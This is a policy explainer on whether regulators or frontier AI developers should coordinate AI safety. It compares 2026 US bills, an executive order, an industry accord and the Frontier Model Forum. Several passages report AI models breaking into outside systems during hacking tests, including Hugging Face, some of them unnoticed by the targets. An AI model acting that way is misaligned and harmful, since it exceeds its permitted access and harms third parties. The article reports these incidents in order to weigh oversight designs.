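# Who should coordinate AI safety: regulators or the developers themselves

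## What coordination means and who does it now

Coordinating artificial intelligence (AI) safety means getting rival developers to test their models, report accidents, share warnings and hold back dangerous systems under common rules. It chiefly concerns frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Companies, officials and researchers disagree about who should be in charge. Some want a regulator, a public body with legal power to set rules for companies and enforce them. Others would leave the work to the developers and to industry bodies that developers create, fund and run. A hybrid, already used in American finance, is a private body that writes and enforces binding rules for its own industry, subject to a government agency's approval.

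The dispute is several years old, but it became a practical one in 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that AI built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* counted two occasions that summer on which Washington improvised limits on access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 29 September the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord with President Donald Trump. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), they made voluntary promises of internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Trump has called the approach "self-policing". Voters seem unconvinced, and in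 a September poll cited in the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Several bills are in circulation, but lawmakers have not agreed on which ideas should become law.

### Five tasks

"Coordination" covers several jobs, and a body that does one of them well may be useless at another. Five matter most.

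1. Agreeing tests and danger thresholds. Before anyone can call a model dangerous, someone has to choose the test and the score above which the result counts. When each developer chooses for itself, one firm's "low risk" may be another's "high", and outsiders cannot compare the two. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) puts this first among its proposals for joint action.

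2. Checking models before release. Pre-release testing looks for dangerous capabilities while the developer can still change the model or withhold it. Testers often want a version without its safeguards, because the safeguards hide what the model could do for someone who got round them. The right moment for the check is itself in dispute. The Hugging Face breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released, so a check just before release would have come too late. Meta rejects pre-release review altogether and offers the government partly trained models and technical staff during training instead, as Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed*, found when they compared five companies' proposals.

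3. Sharing news of incidents and threats. A developer whose own system has escaped a test environment knows something its rivals need to know. Few governments have a settled way of collecting such reports. Of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed, fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Even the word "incident" needs agreement. Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a bill he introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure, would give companies 15 days to report one to the Department of Homeland Security. But it counts only events outside structured testing, and only systems that a company offers to others. On the details in Broadband Breakfast, the bill might well miss the Hugging Face breach.

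4. Deciding together to delay or slow down. This can mean holding back a single model or limiting the pace at which the whole field advances. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such pacing in September, and Pielemeier and colleagues consider it the most consequential disagreement among the companies.

5. Penalising those who break the rules. An industry body can expel a member; a state can fine it. Lieu's bill would allow fines of up to $2 million a day, and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Penalties depend on the other work, since nobody can fairly fine a firm for crossing a threshold that nobody has fixed.

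### The collective-action problem

The usual argument for coordinating companies that all say they want safety is that they face a collective-action problem, in which all would gain if all took care, but each gains by taking less care than the others.

Suppose all the shop owners on a street would like Sundays off. If every shop closes, customers come on Saturday instead and nobody loses much trade. If all but one close, that one takes the others' Sunday customers. Every owner can work this out, so even if none of them is greedy, they all open and work seven days for roughly the takings of six. An owner who decides alone to close on Sundays loses customers. The owners need a rule that covers the whole street and a way to notice who breaks it.

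Frontier developers face a similar choice when they consider another month of testing. A firm that takes the month alone gives its rivals a month's lead, but if all of them take it, their relative positions stay about the same and the public gets safer models. The same reasoning applies between countries. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Meta objects to pre-release review on the grounds that delaying releases "even by a month" could cause the United States to lose its lead.

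The problem is worse for AI than for the shops in one respect. The tired shopkeeper at least bears the burden of opening on Sunday, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who neither built it nor bought it. A developer therefore has reason to spend too little on safety even without rivals. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) makes this argument about preparing for when prevention fails. Everyone shares the benefits of preparation, but only those who fund it bear the costs, so there is systematic underinvestment. He proposes that the various actors tell each other in advance what they would do if a given warning sign appeared, and how they would decide.

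These incentives probably don't harm all five tasks equally. Warning a rival about a new method of attack takes little effort and may bring a warning in return. Agreeing on a test takes some staff time. Delaying a finished model can cost a great deal of revenue, so goodwill is likely to run out there first. This reasoning covers only incentives, and evidence is needed to show whether developers give in to them.

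### Writing, checking and deciding

Arguments about "regulation" and "self-regulation" tend to conflate three powers: writing the rules, checking whether firms comply, and making the final decision when a firm wants to proceed and the checker objects. One body may hold all three, or each may belong to a different body.

Recent American proposals combine them in different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal bills, none of which is law: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. The table also includes the September accord and Google's plan for an industry-funded body under government supervision, which Pielemeier and colleagues describe.

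| Proposal or arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks | Who has the last word on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary, who could block a release |
| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verification organisations | Government, whose approval each release would need |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator runs an evaluation regime, without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Government, which could block dangerous models |
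| Google's proposed body | Industry-funded body under government supervision | Developers certify themselves; audit firms review them yearly | No discretionary government power to block |
| White House accord | Each company, within broad common promises | An internal team and an external auditor that the company hires | The company |

Two of the three bills leave the checking to private organisations but give the government the final decision. In other cases, a government can test a model thoroughly but has no power to stop it. So we learn rather little about who is in charge by asking whether outsiders test the models.

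Whoever has primary responsibility for coordination makes the final decision on whether a developer has done enough to make its product safe. The debate is over who that should be. Responsibility for safety is broader, and nobody in the debate disputes that developers must make their own products safe. Even under the strictest regulator, they would still have to do most of the testing and nearly all of the repair work.

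The heads of the leading AI companies disagree about what kind of body should oversee them, although, as Axios observed, they now want much the same kind of outside testing. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants an agency like the one that oversees American aviation, with the power to block releases from its first day. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind prefers a standards body modelled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US securities brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling in the market. Sam Altman of OpenAI has proposed a US-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that certifies companies and countries. Within the US, OpenAI wants the government's existing testing centre built up, Pielemeier and colleagues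 note, but does not address whether the centre should be able to halt a release.

### Who does what at the end of 2026

No single body performs all five tasks. A mix of private and public organisations does the work, and most of them depend on the developers' consent.

- The developers' own safety frameworks are published policies in which each company sets its danger thresholds and its response to them; the company writes, checks and decides.
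- The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, works on common safety practice and the exchange of warnings.
- Third-party evaluators, organisations outside the developer, test models or audit safety practice; the accord's signatories have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).
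- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements; CAISI, as most people call it, had completed more than 40 evaluations when it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a government body that tests frontier models but does not regulate them.
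- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees general-purpose models under a binding law, the EU AI Act.
- US states have begun to pass binding laws of their own, and none of the three federal bills in the table would override stronger state rules.

CAISI was recently renamed CAISSI. In September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and the centre's new name reflects that change (law firm Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026).

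Joint delay has the least coverage, since nobody on the list has the standing job of deciding that rivals should slow down together. Incident reporting may improve in the United States, where the White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that one of the force's leaders is to build a system through which companies give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. The force has told companies that it will not tolerate late notification, but it discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting, in October.

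### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the closest thing the United States has to a national system of pre-release checks on AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), limits the review to models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and does not cover biological weapons or loss of human control over a model.

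For the review, agencies develop classified benchmarks and set the level of cyber capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, makes that determination after consulting other officials. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The government and the developer choose these partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

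The order's 30-day period comes before a model's release to partners. The public normally gets the model later, so the whole delay can exceed 30 days, as the law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. Some accounts imprecisely describe the period as 30 days before public release. An earlier draft of the order had allowed 90 days.

Review under the order is voluntary. The order expressly states that its review provisions do not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, and a developer that does not take part faces no penalty under it. The order does not provide for a common slowdown. A separate provision supports some sharing of information about threats by creating a voluntary clearinghouse through which government and industry find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches.

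On paper, the developer makes the final decision, but it is harder to judge how far that holds in practice. The administration finalised the detailed framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Hashim and colleagues similarly think the MONITOR Act's licences would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A voluntary scheme can come to work like a licence without any change in the law. The federal government is a large customer for many of these companies, as Fenwick noted, and they may hesitate to refuse it access to their models. Without the text of the framework, outsiders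 cannot tell what happens when officials find something alarming and the developer wants to proceed.

The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require developers to give the NSA access for 30 days before deployment, with a possible 30 more. It would also extend the review to chemical, biological and radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reported that developers could still deploy if the government failed to finish its review in time.

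## The case for putting regulators in charge

People who want regulators in charge disagree on many points, including which agency should do the work and how early it should step in, but they agree that safety rules should apply whether or not a developer likes them. Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said in a November statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't be the exception." Even OpenAI, which such rules would bind, wrote in a June policy blueprint that "democratic governments—not private companies acting alone—must ultimately determine the rules".

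The four arguments for putting regulators in charge support different amounts of state power, and none of them alone supports having a regulator write the rules, do the checking and make the final decision.

### The firm that refuses to join

1. Common safety rules break down if a major developer can stay outside them and profit from doing so.
2. A developer can refuse to join a voluntary scheme, or can leave it, but it cannot opt out of a law.
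3. So common safety rules need the force of law.

The first premise is again the collective-action problem, and a developer could realistically refuse to join the others. When Demis Hassabis proposed his standards body, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised it. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*).

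The case for regulators gets some support from an advocate of industry self-regulation. *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), whose writer admires the nuclear industry's own safety institute and sits on its advisory board, urges AI companies to build something similar. But it also argues that today's calls for regulation will fail "without all the big players on board", and that firms in self-regulating industries act less from altruism than from fear of disaster and of harsher government rules. If that's right, even self-regulation depends on a state that could credibly step in, and the writer doubts that Washington still can.

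This argument supports only a legal duty, which Congress could impose by requiring every developer to join a private body. American law also does little to bind a developer in China, which is presumably why Altman's proposed international forum would certify countries as well as companies.

### Compelling disclosure and stopping a release

1. A developer knows more than anyone else about its own model and has commercial reasons to keep some of that knowledge private.
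2. Judging the danger may also take information that developers lack, such as classified intelligence.
3. Only a state can lawfully force a company to disclose what it knows, combine this with secret intelligence, and stop a release that the company wants.
4. So if anyone is to have these powers, it must be a state.

OpenAI emphasises the second premise in its blueprint, which lists classified intelligence, expertise in defence against chemical and biological weapons, and secure computing among the things no company can replicate. Gottheimer wants the NSA to review models for a related reason. According to MeriTalk, he said that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. These are real advantages, but a government can have them and still be unable to use them. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026),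 a close reading of OpenAI's blueprint written for the Institute for Security + Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan points out that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements do not yet exist in usable form.

The US government's improvised limits on Anthropic's models in June showed that it can already stop a release if determined to. The Commerce Department used export controls, which are meant for sales abroad, and lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who call this "presidential regulation" and consider it less transparent, less accountable and less stable than a statute. So the practical choice in the United States may be whether the government's power to stop releases is governed by published rules.

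### Who chooses the risk

1. Outsiders bear much of the risk from a dangerous model.
2. People who bear a serious risk should have a say in how much of it to accept.
3. They can vote governments in and out, but not the boards of AI companies.
4. So elected governments should decide how much risk is acceptable.

In an October interview with Politico, Altman favoured a "lighter touch" and said that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". The argument for regulators concerns whether he should make that decision for everyone else, even if he may well be right that the benefits justify some harm. A Los Angeles Times columnist replied in *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) that such decisions cannot safely rest with "the Sam Altmans of the world". OpenAI takes a similar position in its blueprint, which would not leave the pace of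 AI innovation to any one lab, company or special interest group.

Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, uses history to make the democratic case in *Slippery slop*. She thinks that calls for self-regulation imply that "America is incapable of managing risk through our democratic government", although it has managed railways and nuclear energy. But she also writes that money has distorted Congress, that judges regularly veto economic fairness measures, and that the Trump administration has stopped enforcing laws against wealthy interests. This weakens her argument, because such a government represents the wishes of the people at risk rather poorly. It also has no mandate from people abroad, who would bear some of the risk from American models but have no vote. Still, American voters replaced the majority in both houses of Congress in November, and they have no comparable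 way to replace OpenAI's management.

### Judging one's own case

1. A developer usually gains revenue by releasing a model and loses it by waiting.
2. Nobody should have the final decision in a case where they stand to gain from one outcome.
3. So someone other than the developer should decide whether a model is safe enough.

Gabriela Ramos, in *What Amodei’s call for an AI pause gets wrong*, wrote that companies that profit from their products "should not be the only actors assessing the risks". She extended the objection to Hassabis's proposed body, arguing that the companies would have too much influence over its organisation and finances. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, also argues that industry self-regulation is not enough. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (2026), he objects that the September accord leaves the companies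 free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Lina Khan offers the example of Meta, which began setting up its own oversight initiatives around 2018. She thinks they served mainly to keep the government away, and says jury trials have since revealed that Meta was concealing evidence of serious harm to children and teenagers. This is a long-standing critic's account of one company and a product other than AI, so it doesn't show how often self-policing fails, but it does illustrate why outsiders might discount a developer's judgment of its own safety.

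The argument supports independent oversight, which does not have to come from government. A state-licensed private auditor could provide it if developers could not choose a lenient one. A government that buys AI from these companies and wants them to stay ahead of China also has a stake in the outcome.

### How much power the state would get

In June 2026 Amodei, the head of a frontier developer, asked for a regulator that could overrule him. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are valuable but can kill many people if firms design or operate them badly. He would base the regulator on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

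Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government would then review the results and could block or reverse the release of a model that presented an unacceptable risk. Developers would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly. To limit abuse, the blocking power would cover only these four risks and include safeguards against political favouritism.

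Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* said the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was then seriously considering. Anthropic's later draft bill is more cautious. According to the law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department would need a federal judge's order to halt a model. Lina Khan has accused Amodei of wanting the companies to police themselves, but she was responding to his September call for developers to slow down together, not to the June essay, which asks for nearly the opposite.

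OpenAI's blueprint, also from June, would require the most capable models to undergo testing by CAISI before release. On Fatima Khan's reading, CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The scheme would then have to rely chiefly on liability in court for severe harm, which the blueprint states only as a single principle. OpenAI also wants one federal framework to replace state laws on frontier safety. California's law is already in force, but several of the federal tests do not exist yet, so Khan worries that if Congress overrode the states first, there might be a period with no working rules.

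Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that proposals like these patch a system that was never sound. They compare American technology law to software in which hasty fixes have piled up until programmers can no longer build on it, because the government kept stretching laws written for other industries. They concede that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary today, but they want Congress to create a new expert agency that would also cover market competition and the protection of personal data. A bill by Senators Peter Welch and Michael Bennet would move in this direction by creating a commission for digital platforms. Broadband Breakfast's *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create ‘Digital FCC’* (2026) lists Wheeler among the bill's supporters. A broad agency could deal with causes that a narrow one would miss, such as a cloud provider's power over the developers that rent from it. But it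 would also take longer to build, which is a serious drawback when the models are changing every few months.

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, would go furthest. Her National AI Charter Act is modeled on bank licensing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). AI companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, smaller ones would need one from a new federal authority, and all would have to renew their charters every ten years. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities and win approval before release. Federal inspectors could directly order an emergency shutdown, and executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury. The plan also includes union seats on boards and a ban on owning both AI systems and the infrastructure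 that runs them. Jayapal has published a framework rather than a bill, and it does not define "AI company".

| Proposal | Who would test | What the state could do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI | Insist on a test, but not block the model |
| Anthropic's June proposal | A government agency or authorised private testers | Block or reverse a release over four named risks |
| New expert agency | Left open; the agency would enforce a duty to test | Enforce rules on safety, transparency, competition and data |
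| Federal charters | Government facilities, with certified nonprofits also testing systems in use | Refuse a company permission to operate, refuse a release, or shut a system down |

Amodei's plan puts the burden of proof on the government, which needs a reason to stop a model, while Jayapal's puts it on the company, which must justify its existence.

### What regulators may not know

Amodei raises one of the main objections to this case in his own essay. He accepts the point, which he associates with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated trade-offs correctly, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. He adds the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people struggle to foresee what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily.

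Amodei thinks these were good reasons for caution in 2023 and 2024. Anthropic already believed that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but nobody knew exactly what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real threats. Amodei says Anthropic has run into this problem several times with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company commits to a rigid list of requirements for future models, requirements that turn out to matter very little may take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. A statute is much harder to rewrite than a company's policy.

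Anthropic first backed disclosure laws, in California, New York and Illinois, so that legislators could use the resulting evidence to write narrow rules for the worst risks. By June 2026 Amodei thought they had that evidence, mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities convinced him that frontier models now threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. He thought regulators now had something definite to regulate, though he didn't think they had become any wiser. His plan also requires them to know less than a general regulator would, because expert testers do the measuring and the government rules on four dangers rather than on the costs and benefits of AI as a whole.

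This is a good answer for cyberattacks, where the danger has already appeared. For biological weapons, it relies partly on a forecast, since Amodei wrote only that such risks "may soon follow". The Hugging Face breach, a month after the essay, strengthened his case on loss of control. But measuring a danger in a particular model is harder than knowing that the danger exists. Fatima Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or progress towards AI that improves itself, both of which fall within Amodei's four areas. A regulator could therefore much more easily justify blocking a model that had just broken into another company's systems than one that had merely done worryingly well on a new and disputed test.

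Waiting for better information also has drawbacks, however, and legislators do not always act when they get it. Doctors had identified black lung, the coal miners' disease, by the middle of the 19th century, but the Los Angeles Times columnist points out that coal dust did not come under federal oversight until 1969.

### What the public wants

If the people exposed to AI's risks should decide which risks to accept, their views matter. The available polls show those views only roughly. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found early in 2026 that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. Hendrix (2026) cites these figures in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* but doesn't give the question's wording or the sample size. The survey came before the summer's breaches, which are unlikely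 to have reduced public concern.

Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56% of voters in a November exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, but it gives no sample size. The figure is a poor guide to opinion on safety because it combines AI with data centres, which many people oppose for their use of water and electricity. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres.

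We can't tell from either result whom the public wants in charge. Someone who thinks the government has done too little might be satisfied with a stronger CAISI or a supervised industry body, or might accept nothing less than Jayapal's charters. But the Annenberg figures suggest that a Republican member of Congress could vote for regulation without defying most Republican voters.

### Congress after the election

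*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 in the new Congress, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Republican votes will matter because Democrats will be short of the 60 Senate votes that most bills need, and well short of the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto by Trump.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) has attracted the most attention, partly because it began with sponsors from both parties. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, and it went to the House committees on energy and commerce and on science, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They would have to publish safety plans, report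 incidents and submit to independent review. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after a written finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but the government would not approve each release. The power extends to a model's development and its use inside the company, so it could in principle reach an unreleased model like the one in the Hugging Face breach. PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, an unofficial summary, lists final orders of up to 90 days, which could be renewed, and civil penalties of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

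*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte told a conference in September he hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. Since then, he and the bill's other sponsor, Trahan, have diverged, mainly over state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released a revised outline that would let stronger state laws survive. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not appeared. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her bill would then please more Democrats but lose its leading Republican supporter.

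Jacobs published the outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day as Trahan's revision, together with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. It would make safety frameworks and incident reports compulsory, with civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger. The sponsors have yet to publish a bill and are still asking experts for advice, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. (Senator Mark Warner has a separate proposal with the same name.)

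These bills and Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act all include some power to stop a model in an emergency, so the idea now has support in both parties. There is less agreement on making developers ask permission first. A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes furthest. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring.

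Lieu wants his own bill passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, when unpassed bills lapse and have to be reintroduced. If his bill lapses, he will be well placed to try again, because his colleagues have elected him to the fourth-highest Democratic post in the House, according to Broadband Breakfast.

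## The case for leaving it to the developers

Defenders of self-regulation argue that developers should write the common rules, check their own compliance and decide when a model is ready, while the state applies the ordinary law that binds every company. Trump took a similar position when he signed the September accord. He thought the companies could monitor themselves without further regulation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

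Other supporters go less far. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Juan Londoño (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump that a national regulator was a flawed idea, but he still wants developers to work closely with the government. Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, wants rival companies to police one another but also considers government regulation essential.

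### Knowledge and speed

A developer sees far more of its model than anyone else, including the training data, the unfinished versions and the records of what the model did in tests. Sometimes nobody else knows anything has gone wrong. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems during testing this summer, and some of the organisations they targeted never noticed, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. A regulator that relied on complaints from victims would have missed the break-ins that went unnoticed.

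Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which people who favour regulators see as a reason to force companies to disclose what they know. But officials can only demand information they know to ask for, and the engineers who built a model have a better idea of where to look. Engineers may also talk more freely to their counterparts at another company than to someone who can fine them. These are good reasons to let developers design most of the tests, but weaker reasons to give them the final decision. Aircraft manufacturers also know more about their aircraft than aviation officials do, yet few passengers would want the manufacturer alone to certify them.

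Developers can also change their methods quickly. When a test stops being useful, perhaps because every new model passes it, a company can replace it in weeks, while a legislature might need years to amend a statute that names it. Bhardwaj argues in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that private oversight can be more adaptive and better informed than legislation alone, and that governments do not yet have the technical capacity, speed or international agreement to oversee frontier AI by themselves.

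But coordination requires several rivals to change their tests together, which is slower than one company changing its own. The record so far is mixed. In December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reports that negotiations had begun only two months earlier, after King Charles III invited the participants to a meeting in Scotland. That was fast, though it is easier to agree on broad principles than on a test that a signatory might fail. Signatories of the White House accord took more than nine weeks to settle dates for its main steps.

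Some regulators also act quickly. PYMNTS reports that bank regulators began acting on the threat of AI-driven hacking months before the accord, and that the European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves. Those regulators already had staff and legal powers, so they did not have to wait for a new law. Developers therefore have a large speed advantage over Congress, but perhaps a much smaller one over an established agency.

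### Working across borders

A company can apply the same safety test in every country where it operates, and an industry body can admit a foreign member without a treaty. This would avoid relying on national law, which has little power over foreign developers. In January 2025 the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described Chinese and Western companies as making increasingly similar safety promises, although the American and Chinese governments had agreed on little about how to regulate powerful generative AI.

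The "Paris call for AI safety and security" is a more recent example. By November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies had signed the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral of France and Cohere of Canada. The companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut systems down when something goes wrong, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The US government did not sign, so OpenAI and Anthropic accepted an international commitment that their own government had not.

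Google, Meta and China did not sign either. BetaKit adds that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. Companies in different countries can make similar promises more easily than their governments can make a treaty. But if an American developer is to delay a model on the understanding that a Chinese one will do the same, it needs a way to check whether the Chinese developer has kept its word, and promises without inspections don't provide one.

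### Hostages of one another

Bhardwaj's main argument is that AI companies are "hostages of one another", because a disaster caused by one may turn the public against all of them. He points to the partial meltdown of a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. American public support for nuclear power fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. Companies with sound reactors suffered for a failure at another company's plant, and by the end of 1979 the industry had created its own safety institute.

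AI developers share a reputation, which changes the incentives of the collective-action problem. A shop that opens on Sunday only takes customers from its neighbours, but a reckless AI developer might also make the public afraid of AI and bring lawsuits and harsh laws down on its rivals. Careful companies therefore have a selfish reason to spend money on watching the others. Bhardwaj suggests that they evaluate one another's frontier models before deployment, share safety information securely, agree on capabilities that nobody should build, and let independent third parties audit compliance. Elon Musk has similarly suggested peer review before the release of advanced models.

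This motive is real, but we do not know how strong it is. The nuclear companies acted after the accident, when the damage to their reputation was already plain. Before an accident, a developer may reasonably expect to earn a great deal from a risky model and to bear only part of the damage to the industry's reputation if it causes an accident. The summer's breaches brought the AI companies together in September. But they would have signed an accord whether they feared for their shared reputation or hoped to prevent legislation, so we cannot infer their motive from the signing.

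Bhardwaj's argument supports a large role for industry bodies, but not primary responsibility. He accepts that an industry scheme can turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise (competition law limits what rivals may agree in any case), and he thinks private coordination works only within a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. He wants governments to require incident reports and independent evaluation, and to act as a "background enforcer".

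### The state's power over a general-purpose technology

Some people would object to a powerful AI regulator even if it were quick and expert. Unlike a reactor, which does one job, the same language model can help people write software, study medicine, draft a complaint to the council and argue about elections. An official who can withhold a model can influence all of these activities and put pressure on a developer whose product annoys the government. England required printers to get a licence for books until 1695, and liberals have distrusted that kind of power ever since, however sensible the reasons for it.

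Zuckerberg's policy essay belongs partly to this tradition. Pielemeier and colleagues quote him as wanting a "balance of power that favors individuals", and he wants advanced AI to spread widely and quickly. The improvised limits on Anthropic's models in June also give some support to the fear of political pressure.

The worry applies much more to some proposals than others. Jayapal's federal charters would give officials a great deal of leverage, while a duty to report that a model has broken into a hospital's computers would give them very little. There is also a liberal case for regulation, because a company's unelected executives can refuse service or change a model's answers too.

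### What the Frontier Model Forum does

The Frontier Model Forum is the developers' main attempt to coordinate safety by themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded it in 2023 as a member-funded industry non-profit, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The founders and several philanthropic donors also created a fund of about $10 million for outside safety research, a tiny sum compared with what the founders spend on building models.

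Much of the Frontier Model Forum's work is technical. Staff from the member companies compare methods and publish reports on topics including how to test for dangerous capabilities, where to set thresholds and how to use outside assessors. In March 2025 the Forum announced that every member had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement gives the companies a standing channel for warnings, so they do not have to negotiate terms during an emergency.

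The best-known example of developers sharing information through the Forum is their effort to detect copying of their models. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on an older model's answers, which can reproduce much of the older model's ability at a far lower cost. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect users, especially in China, who were distilling their models in violation of the companies' terms of service, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

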